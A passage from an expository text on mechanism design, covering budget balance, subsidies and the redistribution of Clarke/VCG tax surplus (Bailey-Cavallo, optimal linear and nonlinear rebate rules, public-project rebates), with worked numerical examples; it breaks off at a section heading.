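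3. Compute the expected total tax, which is the sum of the expected Groves terms minus (n − 1) times the expected value of S.

These are the taxes of Krishna and Perry's generalized Clarke mechanism, and no other efficient mechanism that the agents will join can raise more on average. Any efficient mechanism, whether truth is always the best report or only best on average, gives each agent the same average utility as some Groves mechanism, and the taxes here leave the type most reluctant to join indifferent to joining. So if the expected total is negative, efficient decisions with voluntary participation need outside money. Krishna and Perry also prove the converse, that if the expected total is zero or positive, some efficient and voluntary mechanism balances exactly at every set of reports, though truth is then the best report only on average. They start from the expected-externality mechanism,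 which balances exactly but which some types may refuse to join, and add fixed payments between the agents that sum to zero.

Steven Williams independently used a similar approach. According to Krishna and Perry, he showed that no Groves mechanism for two traders is both voluntary and balanced, and then studied trade among more than two people.

For an owner and a buyer whose values are uniform between 0 and 100, S is the higher of the two values and averages 66.7.

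- The most reluctant buyer has a value of 0. The best total would then be the owner's value, which averages 50, and the buyer gets nothing by staying out. The buyer's Groves term averages 50.
- The most reluctant owner has a value of 100. The best total would then be 100, but the owner has that already. The owner's Groves term is 0.

The expected total tax is 50 − 66.7 = −16.7, which is the subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite found. If nobody owned the object, each agent would be most reluctant to take part at a value of 0, and each agent's Groves term would average 50, so the expected total would be 100 − 66.7 = +33.3. In general, if nobody can be hurt by a decision and staying out is worth nothing, the Clarke mechanism never runs a deficit, so the test always succeeds.

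For the bridge, suppose that its worth to each agent can be anything from zero upwards and that the designer can't impose cost shares. The most reluctant type has no use for the bridge. With that type in place of any one agent, the other two would not build, so every Groves term is zero. Each agent pays 90 minus what the bridge is worth to the other two:

| | Worth of the bridge | Payment | Utility |
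|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| Agent 2 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 80 | 15 |

Everyone now gains, but the payments fall 10 short of the cost. This happens whenever the bridge is worth more than it costs. Krishna and Perry conclude that if a shortfall is possible, no efficient and voluntary mechanism can always cover the cost.

### Shared ownership

A seller has a reason to overstate how much they value an object and a buyer has a reason to understate it, but someone who owns half of the object may end up as either. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners, such as heirs to a farm, who each own a share of something that one of them should take over. Their values for the whole are independent draws from the same distribution. A partner who stays out keeps their share, which is worth that fraction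 of their value for the whole.

The most reluctant partner is now somewhere in the middle. Partners with high values expect to buy and partners with low values expect to sell, and both gain from the deal. The partner who gains least is the one whose chance of winning equals their present share, so that on average they neither buy nor sell. For two partners with values uniform between 0 and 100, a half-owner is most reluctant at a value of 50. With such a partner, the best total averages 62.5, and staying out is worth 25, so each Groves term averages 37.5. The expected total tax is 75 − 66.7 = 8.3. The same calculation for other shares gives:

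| Shares of the two partners | Most reluctant values | Expected total tax |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50 and 50 | 8.3 |
| 60% and 40% | 60 and 40 | 7.3 |
| 79% and 21% | 79 and 21 | about 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 90 and 10 | −7.7 |
| 100% and 0% | 100 and 0 | −16.7 |

With equal shares, this Groves mechanism never runs a deficit, whatever the partners report. If the two values lie on opposite sides of 50, the taxes sum to zero. If they lie on the same side, the surplus is the distance from 50 to the nearer value. A partner may still lose by joining. If the values are 100 and 80, the second partner gives up a half share worth 40 and receives only 25.

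Cramton and colleagues prove that equal shares allow an efficient, voluntary and balanced buyout whatever the distribution of values, while sole ownership never does, however many buyers there are. Any division short of sole ownership allows such a buyout for some distribution. For n partners with uniform values, it is possible exactly when the sum of the shares, each raised to the power n/(n − 1), is at most n/(n + 1). The largest share one partner can hold under this condition is 79% with two partners, 82% with 20 and 88% with 200.

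They also describe a bidding game that carries out every feasible buyout. The highest bidder takes the object, and each partner pays their own bid minus the average of the others' bids, so the payments sum to zero. Partners with large shares receive a fixed compensation beforehand. In equilibrium, two equal partners with values of 80 and 40 would bid 32 and 8, and the first would pay the second 24. The partners do not bid their true values, and each bid is optimal only given what that partner believes about the other.

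The initial allocation of property therefore matters. The US Federal Communications Commission had proposed to give out cellular-telephone licences by lottery. A lottery creates a single owner, and then no resale procedure is sure to move the licence to the firm that values it most. Cramton and colleagues recommend that the applicants treat their equal chances as equal shares and use the bidding game instead. *Dissolving multi-partnerships efficiently* (Yenmez, 2012) shows the same contrast with several different goods. An efficient, balanced and voluntary exchange is possible if everyone owns an equal share of every good, but not if each person owns a separate good.

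### Joining before the values are known

An owner and a buyer may also agree on a mechanism before either knows their own value, for example when two firms sign a long-term contract. Each firm will then accept a charge up to its expected gain. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, show when such charges remove the deficit at every set of reports while truth remains each side's best report, whatever the other side says. It is enough that the buyer's average value is at least as high as the owner's. For a public project, it is enough that the expected total value exceeds the cost.

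With values distributed uniformly between 0 and 100, their mechanism always leaves the designer with at least 8.3. But the contract has to be binding, because the buyer would sometimes rather withdraw. For example, when the owner's value turns out to be 30 and the buyer's 50, the buyer pays about 54.

### Accepting a limited subsidy

Where traders already know their values, a designer with some outside money can spend it in two ways. The first is to give up some efficiency and use a small subsidy to recover part of it. Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, study markets in which each buyer wants one unit, each seller has one, and only certain pairs can trade. Participation is voluntary, and truth is the best report on average. They compute the share of the maximum expected gain that the best mechanism secures under the least favourable distributions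 of values:

| Expected subsidy, as a share of the maximum gain | Guaranteed share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | at least 56.6% |
| 10% | about 73.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

The first 1% of subsidy therefore raises the guaranteed share of the gain by more than six percentage points, while guaranteeing full efficiency costs as much as the trade is worth. These figures are for the worst case, and two traders with uniform values already get 84% of the gain without any subsidy.

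The second way is to keep efficiency and truthfulness and limit the largest possible deficit. Le and colleagues start from the mechanism in which the buyer pays the owner's value and the owner receives the buyer's. With values between 0 and 100, its deficit averages 16.7 but can reach 100. The average can't be lowered, because it is the smallest subsidy possible under Myerson and Satterthwaite's result. But if traders need to gain only on average, the designer can spread the cost more evenly by changing the Groves terms. The buyer pays an extra amount equal to what the owner would gain by selling at 50, and the owner pays an extra amount equal to what the buyer would gain by buying at 50. Each also receives a fixed 12.5, the average of each extra charge.

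| Owner's value | Buyer's value | Original deficit | New deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 25 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | −5 |

The deficit never exceeds 25, and Le and colleagues prove that no efficient, truthful and voluntary mechanism can guarantee a smaller maximum. When the owner's value is 30 and the buyer's is 50, the deficit is slightly higher than before. In the last row there is no sale but the buyer still pays 17.5, so a buyer who could refuse after seeing the bill would do so.

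Larger markets need a smaller subsidy relative to the gains from trade. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers and uniform values, Le and colleagues find that the average total deficit approaches 25 as the market grows. The gains from trade grow in proportion to the number of traders. With 100 buyers and 100 sellers, the gains are around 2,500, so a subsidy of about 1% of that pays for full efficiency. The lowest possible ceiling on the deficit also approaches 25, so a fund slightly larger than that would cover the deficit whatever the agents report.

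## Returning the surplus in auctions without spoiling the incentives

When nobody owns the object at the start, the designer has a surplus instead of a deficit. The Clarke mechanism collects 7 from agent 1, and with no seller to receive it, the agents keep only 3 of the 10 that the decision is worth. The obvious remedy is to return the 7 in equal shares of 7/3.

Agent 2 then has a reason to lie. It loses the auction either way, but its bid sets the price, and it now receives a third of that price. By bidding 9.99 instead of 7, it raises its refund from 2.33 to 3.33. Agent 3 can do the same. Neither knows agent 1's value, so one of them may bid above it. If agent 2 bids 11, it wins an object worth 7 to it, and the group loses 3.

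Suppose two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 100. Under equal sharing, each bids 33.3 plus two thirds of their value in equilibrium, so a bidder with a value of 40 bids 60, and one with a value of 80 bids 86.7. The object still goes to the bidder who values it more, but only because both exaggerate in the same way, which requires them to hold the same correct beliefs about each other.

Withholding the refund from the agent who sets the price doesn't help. Agents 1 and 3 would then share the 7, and agent 2 would get nothing. But if agent 2 bids 3, agent 3 sets the price at 4, and agent 2 gets half of that.

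A refund preserves the incentive to report truthfully only if the agent's own report can't change it. The designer's only choice is therefore the rebates r_i, the amounts by which the Groves taxes fall below the Clarke taxes. Choosing them is difficult because agent i's report helps determine how much money comes in but can't be used to set r_i.

### The Bailey-Cavallo rule

The designer can return money to agent i without distorting its incentives by promising it a share of the revenue that will be collected regardless of its report. The Bailey-Cavallo rule holds the others' reports fixed, finds the smallest total Clarke tax that any report by agent i could produce, and pays agent i 1/n of that total.

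In an auction of one object, the smallest total tax an agent can bring about by changing its own bid is always the second-highest of the others' bids. For example, if the others bid 7 and 4, agent 1 can lower the price to 4 by bidding 4 or less, but can't lower it further.

| | Others' bids | Smallest total tax | Rebate | Utility after rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7, 4 | 4 | 4/3 | 4.33 |
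| Agent 2 | 10, 4 | 4 | 4/3 | 1.33 |
| Agent 3 | 10, 7 | 7 | 7/3 | 2.33 |
| Total | | | 5 | 8 |

The agents get back 5 of the 7 and end up with 8 between them instead of 3.

The proof that the rule works is short:

- It is truthful because agent i's rebate is a function of the others' reports only, so it is part of the Groves term.
- It never runs a deficit. Agent i's actual report is one of the reports over which the rule takes the minimum, so the minimum can't exceed the actual total tax T. Each rebate is therefore at most T/n, and the n rebates add up to at most T.

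The rebates are also never negative, so anyone who was willing to join under the Clarke mechanism still is. Agent 3 gets a larger rebate than agent 2 although it values the object less, but agent 2 can't get the larger rebate by bidding low, because its rebate is computed from other agents' bids, 10 and 4.

With n bidders, the two highest each receive 1/n of the third-highest bid, and everyone else receives 1/n of the second-highest. The amount left over is 2/n times the gap between the second-highest and third-highest bids. In Cavallo's example, the bids are 10, 8, 5 and 4, and the rule returns 6.5 of the 8 collected.

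When n bidders' values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the leftover money averages 2/(n(n + 1)). Three bidders then keep a combined 0.58 on average, compared with 0.25 under the Clarke mechanism and 0.5 if the item is given away by lottery. Ten bidders keep 0.89 of a possible 0.91.

With two bidders the rule returns nothing, since either bidder could bring the price to zero by bidding zero. No other rule can do better if its rebates never total less than zero, meaning that the designer never uses them to collect extra money. If agent 1 bids 0, no money comes in to return, so r_1(agent 2's bid) + r_2(0) must be exactly 0. Likewise, the case where agent 2 bids 0 shows that r_1(0) + r_2(agent 1's bid) is 0, and the case where both bid 0 shows that r_1(0) + r_2(0) is 0. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third shows that r_1 + r_2 is 0 at every pair of bids. Guo (2010), in *Computationally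 Feasible Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design*, proves a similar result for identical objects when there is only one more bidder than there are objects, as when three housemates share two parking spaces.

### What the rule requires

The rule has two origins. In 1997, Martin Bailey proposed paying each agent 1/n of the total tax that would come in if that agent were absent. Cavallo instead used the lowest total tax that any report by the agent could produce. The two versions agree in a single-object auction but differ when an extra bidder can lower the total tax.

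Suppose there are two objects, A and B. Agent 1 values the pair at 10 and either object alone at 0, agent 2 values A at 10, and agent 3 values B at 10. Agents 2 and 3 win and pay nothing, because each one's value alone already matches agent 1's. If either of them were absent, the other would tie with agent 1 and the winner would pay 10. Bailey's version therefore pays 10/3 each to agents 2 and 3 even though the auction raised no money, while Cavallo's version pays nothing.

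The rule also relies on what the designer knows about the bidders. In a single-object auction, it assumes that agents who don't win don't care who does. Suppose agent 3 could report a value of 10 for agent 1 winning. Agent 1 would then win even if its own valuation did not count, nobody would be pivotal, and the total tax would be zero, so agent 3's rebate would also have to be zero. Cavallo proves that if agents may have any valuations, no efficient, truthful and voluntary mechanism can return anything without risking a deficit. Auctions allow rebates because the designer can rule out most of these valuations.

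The designer must also know the number of bidders in advance. Guo notes that rebates are typically unsuitable for auctions open to everyone, because people would join just to collect them.

### The most that a rule can guarantee

Cavallo argued that among rules that treat all bidders alike, none ever returns more from an auction of one object than the Bailey-Cavallo rule. His argument assumes that the best rebate always rises with the second-highest of the others' bids, whatever the remaining bids are. In Guo's counterexample, the five bids are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Bailey-Cavallo returns 2.60 of the 3 collected, and another rule returns 2.73. If the fourth bid is 2 instead of 1, Bailey-Cavallo still returns 2.60, but the other rule returns 2.47.

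Neither rule always returns more, so a designer needs a way to compare them. One option is to use the fraction of the total tax that a rule returns in the worst case over all possible bids. Bailey-Cavallo does worst when the third-highest bid is zero. The two highest bidders then get no rebate, and the rule returns (n − 2)/n of the tax.

An upper limit for all rules follows from the alternating-difference test for exact balance. Suppose every bid is either 0 or 1, which gives 2^n combinations. No agent's rebate depends on its own bid, so the rebates in all the combinations with an even number of 1s add up to the same amount as the rebates in all those with an odd number. The Clarke tax is 1 when at least two agents bid 1, and otherwise zero. So the tax is 1 in

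- 2^(n−1) − 1 of the even combinations, all except the one in which everybody bids 0;
- 2^(n−1) − n of the odd combinations, all except the n in which only one agent bids 1.

Where no tax comes in, the rebates must total zero, because a positive total would be a deficit and a negative one would take even more from the agents. In the odd combinations, the rebates can't exceed the tax, so they add up to at most 2^(n−1) − n. The rebates in the even combinations add up to the same amount, and they have to cover 2^(n−1) − 1 taxes of 1. In at least one of these combinations, the rule therefore returns no more than

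(2^(n−1) − n) / (2^(n−1) − 1) = 1 − (n − 1)/(2^(n−1) − 1)

of the tax. With three bidders this is 1/3, which Bailey-Cavallo achieves. With ten it is 502/511, or 98.2%, whereas Bailey-Cavallo guarantees only 80%.

A rule that reaches the limit exists for every n. Moulin found it, and so, independently, did Guo and Vincent Conitzer, who looked for it among linear rules. In a linear rule, agent i receives

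r_i = c_0 + c_1 × the highest of the others' bids + c_2 × the second-highest + … + c_(n−1) × the lowest.

A linear rule that never charges agents extra and never runs a deficit must have c_0 = 0, because no money comes in when all bids are zero. It must also have c_1 = 0, because when only one bid is positive, there is still no revenue, and every other agent would receive c_1 times that bid. Bailey-Cavallo is the linear rule with c_2 = 1/n and all other coefficients zero.

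A linear rule only needs to be checked on bids of 0 and 1. The bids 10, 7 and 4, for example, are the sum of three lists, each a multiple of a list of 0s and 1s: (4, 4, 4), (3, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 0). The Clarke tax and the rebates on the original bids are the sums of those on the three lists, so a rule that returns between 98% and 100% of the tax on each list also does so on the original bids. This leaves a finite number of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve. Guo gives the solution in general form. With four bidders, each agent receives 2/7 of the second-highest of the others' bids minus 1/7 of the third-highest. If two or four of the bids are 1 and the rest are 0, the rule returns 4/7 of the tax. If three are 1, it returns the whole tax.

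A higher c_2 alone would return too much when several bids are close together. The subtraction reduces the amount returned when the next bid is also high, so the rule can put more weight on the second-highest bid.

With p identical objects and n bidders who each want one, the guaranteed fraction becomes

1 − C(n−1, p) / [C(n−1, p) + C(n−1, p+1) + … + C(n−1, n−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Bailey-Cavallo guarantees 1 − (p + 1)/n. With ten bidders and five objects, the optimal guarantee is 51% and Bailey-Cavallo's is 40%. With eight objects, both are 10%, and with nine, both are zero. For a fixed number of objects, the fraction lost under the optimal rule roughly halves with each additional bidder.

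Moulin measured the leftover as a share of the best total value instead of a share of the tax, and arrived at the same rule. The two measures lead to different rules only if there are several objects and the designer lets agents lose by taking part. Guo also finds the best rule for a designer who accepts small deficits. With ten bidders and one object, that rule leaves a surplus or deficit of at most 0.9% of the Clarke tax, compared with a surplus of up to 1.8% when deficits aren't allowed.

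The guarantee also holds for bidders who want several units, as long as each further unit is worth no more to them than the one before. Guo shows that if further units may be worth more, no rule for selling two or more units returns a positive fraction of the surplus in the worst case.

### Rules that are best on average

The worst case may be rare, so a designer who knows the distribution of bidders' values can instead look for the rule that leaves the least money unreturned on average. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, Guo finds that Bailey-Cavallo leaves less unreturned on average than the worst-case optimal rule with four to six bidders, but more with eight or more.

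Guo and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal-in-Expectation Redistribution Mechanisms*, solve this problem for linear rules. Their rules for one object concentrate the entire leftover in a single gap between neighbouring bids. For any even number k from 2 to n − 1, there is a linear rule whose leftover is always

(n − 1)/C(n, k) × (the kth-highest bid − the next-highest bid).

The rule with k = 2 is Bailey-Cavallo. For larger groups, a k near n/2 is much better because C(n, k) is much larger. With ten bidders and k = 4, each agent receives 1/8 of the second-highest of the others' bids, minus 1/28 of the third-highest, plus 3/280 of the fourth-highest. The leftover is 9/210, or about 4%, of the gap between the fourth- and fifth-highest bids. The designer chooses the k with the smallest expected leftover.

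| Bidders | Guaranteed fraction, Bailey-Cavallo | Guaranteed fraction, worst-case optimal | Average leftover, Bailey-Cavallo | Average leftover, worst-case optimal | Average leftover, best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 50% | 57% | 0.100 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 67% | 84% | 0.048 | 0.069 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 80% | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
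| 20 | 90% | 99.996% | 0.005 | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |

(The averages are for one object and values uniform between 0 and 1.)

The best linear rule depends on the distribution of bidders' values, but its average leftover has the same upper bound for every distribution on a given range. With one object and n bidders, the average leftover is at most (n − 1)/2^(n−1) of that range, or 1.8% for ten bidders.

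These rules may leave an agent worse off than staying out. If the highest bid is nearly always close to some known upper limit U, k = 0 may be best. Each agent then receives the highest of the others' bids minus (n − 1)/n times U, and the leftover is n − 1 times the gap between U and the highest bid. If U is 100 and the bids are 10, 7 and 4, agent 3 gets no object and pays 56.7. Guo and Conitzer show that if the distribution treats all agents alike, each agent still expects to gain by joining. A designer who could also tolerate deficits could instead pay every agent 1/n of the expected Clarke tax, which leaves nothing over on average.

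Linear rules are not the best possible for small groups. Guo and Conitzer also divide the range of values into equal steps and let each bidder's rebate depend only on which steps the other bids fall into. Such a rule is a finite list of numbers, one for each combination of steps. A computer finds the best list that avoids a deficit even if every bid lies at the bottom of its step. If the no-deficit requirement has to hold only on average within each combination of steps, the same calculation gives an upper bound on how well any continuous rebate rule can do.

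| Bidders | Average Clarke tax | Returned by the best linear rule | Returned by the step rule | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.422 | 0.427 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.645 |
| 6 | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.704 |

With three bidders, the step rule returns 84% of the tax, compared with 67% for the linear rule, and no continuous rule could return more than about 85%. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of bidders that Guo and Conitzer used 100 steps for three bidders but only 15 for six. With six bidders, the step rule's advantage has almost disappeared. For larger groups they recommend linear rules, which return 99.5% of the average tax with ten bidders.

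### When no rule is better for every agent

A designer without a distribution, who doesn't want to plan for the worst case either, can at least avoid individually dominated rules, which the designer could replace with one that sometimes pays an agent more and never pays anyone less. Guo and colleagues give an exact test. A rule without deficits is undominated in this sense if and only if, for every agent i and all reports of the others,

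r_i = the smallest value, over all reports agent i could make, of (the total Clarke tax − the others' rebates).

The right-hand side is the most the designer can promise agent i without risking a deficit, if the other rebates stay as they are. The rule passes if every agent already gets this much, because any increase for agent i would then lead to a deficit at some report agent i could make, unless another agent's rebate fell. If some agent gets less at some reports, the designer can raise that agent's rebate there without harming anyone.

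For one object, Bailey-Cavallo passes the test. Suppose the other two agents bid 7 and 4, so agent 1 gets a rebate of 4/3. If agent 1 also bid 4, the Clarke tax would be 4 and each of the three agents would get 4/3, so the rebates would add up to exactly the tax. In general, agent i can match the second-highest of the others' bids, which makes the second-highest and third-highest of all the bids equal and leaves no surplus.

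The worst-case optimal rule can fail the test. Guo works through four bids of 13, 10, 8 and 5, on which it returns 7 of the 10 collected. The designer can improve it by taking the agents in some order and raising each one's rebate function to the limit before moving on to the next. If the bidder with 8 comes first, followed by the bidders with 10, 13 and 5, the first two get a higher rebate than before and the other two get the same:

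| Bid | Original rebate | Improved rebate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.14 | 4.29 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.43 |
| 13 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Total | 7 | 10 |

This order returns everything. Averaged over all possible orders, 0.3 remains. The improved rule passes the test, but it favours agents who come early in the order. To treat everyone alike, the designer can instead raise each agent's rebate by only 1/n of the available amount and repeat this step. The first step, starting from no rebates, gives the Bailey-Cavallo rule. Further steps approach a rule that passes the test.

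The standard is different if the designer compares rules only by their total rebate. Guo shows that when the objects are identical and each bidder wants one, the only linear rules that treat all bidders alike and that no other rule beats on the total are those that confine the leftover to a single gap.

### Different objects

The Bailey-Cavallo rule also applies when the objects differ. Cavallo gives an example with two goods and three agents, who may want one or both:

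| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of both | Clarke tax | Rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agent 3 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 3.33 |

Agent 2 gets B and agent 3 gets A, for a total value of 13. The agents pay 11 in Clarke taxes, which leaves them with 2. The rebates return 9.67, so they end up with 11.67.

Linear rebate rules don't extend as easily to objects that differ. In *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects*, Gujar and Narahari (2011) study p different objects and more than p agents, each of whom wants one object and may value each object at any amount. They consider rebates that are linear in the agents' ranked bids, with a separate coefficient for each object. No such rule can guarantee to return any positive fraction of the tax if it is voluntary, never runs a deficit and is the same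 for all agents.

The reason is that a linear rule of this kind can't distinguish two agents who want the same object from two who don't. Suppose there are two objects, A and B. If agent 1 values both at 1 and agent 2 values only A at 1, agent 2 gets A, agent 1 gets B, and no tax comes in. The other agents' rebates must then be zero, which forces the coefficients on the two highest-ranked bids to be zero. Now suppose agent 1 values A at 5 and B at 1, agent 2 values them at 3 and 2, and nobody else wants either. Agent 1 gets A and pays a tax of 1, because agent 2 has to take B instead. But no agent receives a rebate, since the only bids above zero are the two with zero coefficients.

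Gujar and Narahari point out that their result doesn't cover every kind of linear rule. Someone could sort all the separate values, regardless of which agents they belong to, and use a linear function of those. They also describe two ways around the result:

- The values may be linked. If the objects are advertising slots on a web page, and each agent's value for a slot is the number of clicks it gets times the agent's value per click, a single number describes each agent. Bids then have a natural order, and linear rules can again guarantee a positive fraction.
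- The rule need not be linear. Bailey-Cavallo guarantees at least (n − 2p)/n of the tax, because at most 2p agents affect the total tax and each of the others gets the full 1/n of it.

Gujar and Narahari proposed a better nonlinear rule, HETERO. Agent i's rebate is a weighted sum of the total Clarke tax without agent i, the average total tax without agent i and one other agent, the average without agent i and two others, and so on. With two objects and five agents, the rebate is 3/11 of the total tax without agent i minus 2/11 of the average total tax without agent i and one other agent. They chose the weights so that the rule matches the worst-case optimal rule when the objects are identical.

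They could not prove that HETERO never runs a deficit. They checked 100,000 random sets of bids for each of many group sizes, found no deficit, and conjectured that the rule is worst-case optimal. According to *Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms Through Neural Networks* (Manisha, Jawahar and Gujar, 2018), Guo later proved the conjecture for agents who each want one object. HETERO then guarantees the same fraction as the optimal rule for identical objects. With 50 agents and 2 objects, that fraction is above 0.999999, whereas Bailey-Cavallo guarantees at most 0.94.

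### Searching by computer

Most of these rules came from a mixture of computer search and proof. Searching all possible rebate functions is impractical for all but the smallest auctions, so Guo chooses a family of rules described by a few numbers, has a computer find the best numbers, and then works out by hand how much better a rule outside the family could be. For the worst case with identical objects, no rule outside the linear family does better than the best linear rule, but for the average case with few bidders, some step rules do.

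Manisha and colleagues replaced the hand-picked family with a neural network, which can approximate any continuous function. They trained networks on large numbers of randomly generated bids to choose rebates that either returned as much as possible on average or maximised the fraction returned in the worst case. The networks matched existing solutions, including the worst-case solution for different objects. For identical objects, the networks with nonlinear rebates returned more on average than the best linear rule.

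They describe nonlinear rules for that last problem as unexplored, but Guo and Conitzer's step rules had already outperformed the linear ones ten years earlier. Guo and Conitzer's ceilings also limit what any network can gain. With three bidders and one object, a network can add at most about 0.09 to the linear rule's 0.33. The networks are more useful for different objects and average performance, where Manisha and colleagues knew of no formula for the best rule and found their network's results reasonable. A designer using such a network would still have to show that it never runs a deficit, because good results on random bids don't rule out a deficit on bids it wasn't trained on.

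## Returning the surplus from a public project

The Bailey-Cavallo rule pays each agent 1/n of the smallest total tax that could be collected whatever that agent reports, given the others' reports. It can return most of the money in an auction. In the bridge example it returns nothing, although the Clarke mechanism collects 35 in tax and the gain from building the bridge is 5.

Suppose that the bridge may be worth anything from 0 to its cost of 90 to each agent, and that the cost shares are 30 each. Agent 1 faces reports of 15 and 10. If agent 1 reports 0, the group does not build, nobody is pivotal, and the total tax is zero. Agent 2 faces reports of 70 and 10. If agent 2 reports 90, the group builds and would still build without any one of the three agents, so the total tax is again zero. In general, a report of 90 makes the total tax zero if the others' reports add up to at least 60, which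 is their share of the cost, and a report of 0 does so otherwise. The guaranteed tax is therefore always zero, and so is every rebate.

Clarke therefore passes the test for undominated rules here, and no no-deficit Groves mechanism individually dominates it.

### Why no rule always collects less in total

With equal shares, the designer also can't improve on the Clarke mechanism by raising some agents' taxes to lower others' by more, because no Groves mechanism that avoids a deficit collectively dominates it. Apt and colleagues announced this result in 2008, and Guo and colleagues give the proof. For three agents and the bridge, the argument runs as follows.

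1. Suppose some rule does dominate Clarke. Average it over all the ways of assigning the agents to its rebate functions. The result has a single rebate function r, the same for every agent, which depends on the other two reports but not on who made them. Clarke's total tax doesn't depend on who made which report either, so the averaged rule still never runs a deficit and still dominates Clarke.
2. At every set of reports, the three rebates add up to at least zero, or the agents would do worse than under Clarke. Where Clarke collects nothing, they also add up to at most zero, or there would be a deficit. So wherever Clarke collects nothing, they add up to exactly zero.
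3. If all three report 0, Clarke collects nothing, so 3r(0, 0) = 0.
4. If the reports are 0, 0 and x, with x below 60, Clarke again collects nothing. Two agents face the reports 0 and x, and one faces 0 and 0. So 2r(0, x) + r(0, 0) = 0, and r(0, x) is zero.
5. If the reports are 0, x and y, with x + y below 60, then r(x, y) + r(0, x) + r(0, y) = 0, and r(x, y) is zero.
6. If x + y is 60 or more, the same steps work with reports of 90 in place of 0.

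Every rebate is therefore zero, and the supposed improvement is the Clarke mechanism itself. With more agents, the induction has more steps but is otherwise the same. The induction fails in an auction because the Clarke mechanism collects nothing only when at most one bid is above zero, so step 5 cannot be applied.

According to Guo and colleagues, Moulin proved the result in 1986 for a choice among any finite number of options that cost nothing, and Laffont and Maskin had earlier proved it for two options. With two agents, Clarke's rule is the only one that survives the comparison and treats both alike, because it collects nothing whenever they make the same report, so no rebate can be positive. With three or more agents there are others, as Moulin pointed out to Guo and colleagues.

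### Unequal shares

The trick of reporting 0 or 90 depends on equal shares. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a project costs 100 and the three agents' shares are 10, 40 and 50. Agents 2 and 3 report that it is worth 10 and 70 to them, which makes their valuations −30 and 20. The Clarke taxes then depend on agent 1's report:

| Agent 1's report | Decision | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Agent 3 pays | Total tax |
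|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Don't build | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | Don't build | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 30 | Build | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | Build | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Agent 1 can't push the total tax below 10. Its share of the cost is so small that it can oppose the project by at most 10, which doesn't cancel agent 3's support of 20, so agent 2's objection remains pivotal. If agent 1 instead supports the project strongly enough for it to go ahead, agent 1 pays 10, because the other two together oppose the project by 10. With equal shares, every agent can oppose the project as strongly as any other, so this positive lower bound on the total doesn't arise.

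The Bailey-Cavallo rule therefore pays agent 1 a third of 10, or 3.33, whatever agent 1 reports. If agent 1 reports 60, agents 2 and 3 get no rebate, because either of them could have brought the total to zero, and the group recovers 3.33 of the 10 collected. This modest rebate is enough for the rule to dominate Clarke individually. Like any improvement on Clarke, the rule sometimes makes a net payment to an agent. If agent 1 reports 0, it owes no tax and still receives 3.33. Guo and colleagues show that such cases exist for any number of agents from three up.

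### The worst-case ratio

Dominance leaves out some trades that a designer might well accept, such as a worse result where Clarke does very well in exchange for a better one where Clarke does badly. The usual way to judge such a trade is the worst-case ratio, which is the lowest value, over all possible sets of reports, of

the agents' total utility / S.

The ratio makes little sense with the valuations used so far, because S is zero whenever the group does not build, and for the bridge the ratio is −30/5. *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems* (Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues, 2012) therefore counts an unspent share as value. Each agent's valuation is the 30 they keep if there is no bridge, and what the bridge is worth to that agent if there is one. This raises every valuation by 30 under both decisions, so it changes neither the decision nor the taxes. S becomes the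 total reported worth or the cost, whichever is higher. In the example, S is 95, the Clarke mechanism leaves the agents with 60, and the ratio is 63%.

Measuring taxes against S makes any mechanism look better than measuring them against the group's gain from building. The tax of 35 is 37% of S but seven times that gain, so a ratio close to 1 only means that the taxes are small compared with the cost of the project.

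Clarke's worst-case ratio is 1/n. The worst case arises when one agent values the bridge at its whole cost and the others at nothing. That agent gets the bridge and pays a tax equal to the others' shares, which is (n − 1)/n of S. For three agents, Naroditskiy and colleagues found a Groves mechanism with a ratio of 2/3. It sometimes does much worse than Clarke:

| Reports | S | Total tax, Clarke | Ratio, Clarke | Total tax, three-agent rule | Ratio, three-agent rule |
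|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 15, 10 | 95 | 35 | 63% | 23.3 | 75% |
| 90, 0, 0 | 90 | 60 | 33% | 30 | 67% |
| 90, 90, 0 | 180 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 90, 90, 90 | 270 | 0 | 100% | 90 | 67% |

When all three agents want the bridge badly, nobody is pivotal and the Clarke mechanism collects nothing, while the three-agent rule takes 30 from each agent. Clarke is undominated because it does better than the three-agent rule in the last row. The second row, however, makes its ratio half that of the three-agent rule.

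### How high the ratio can go

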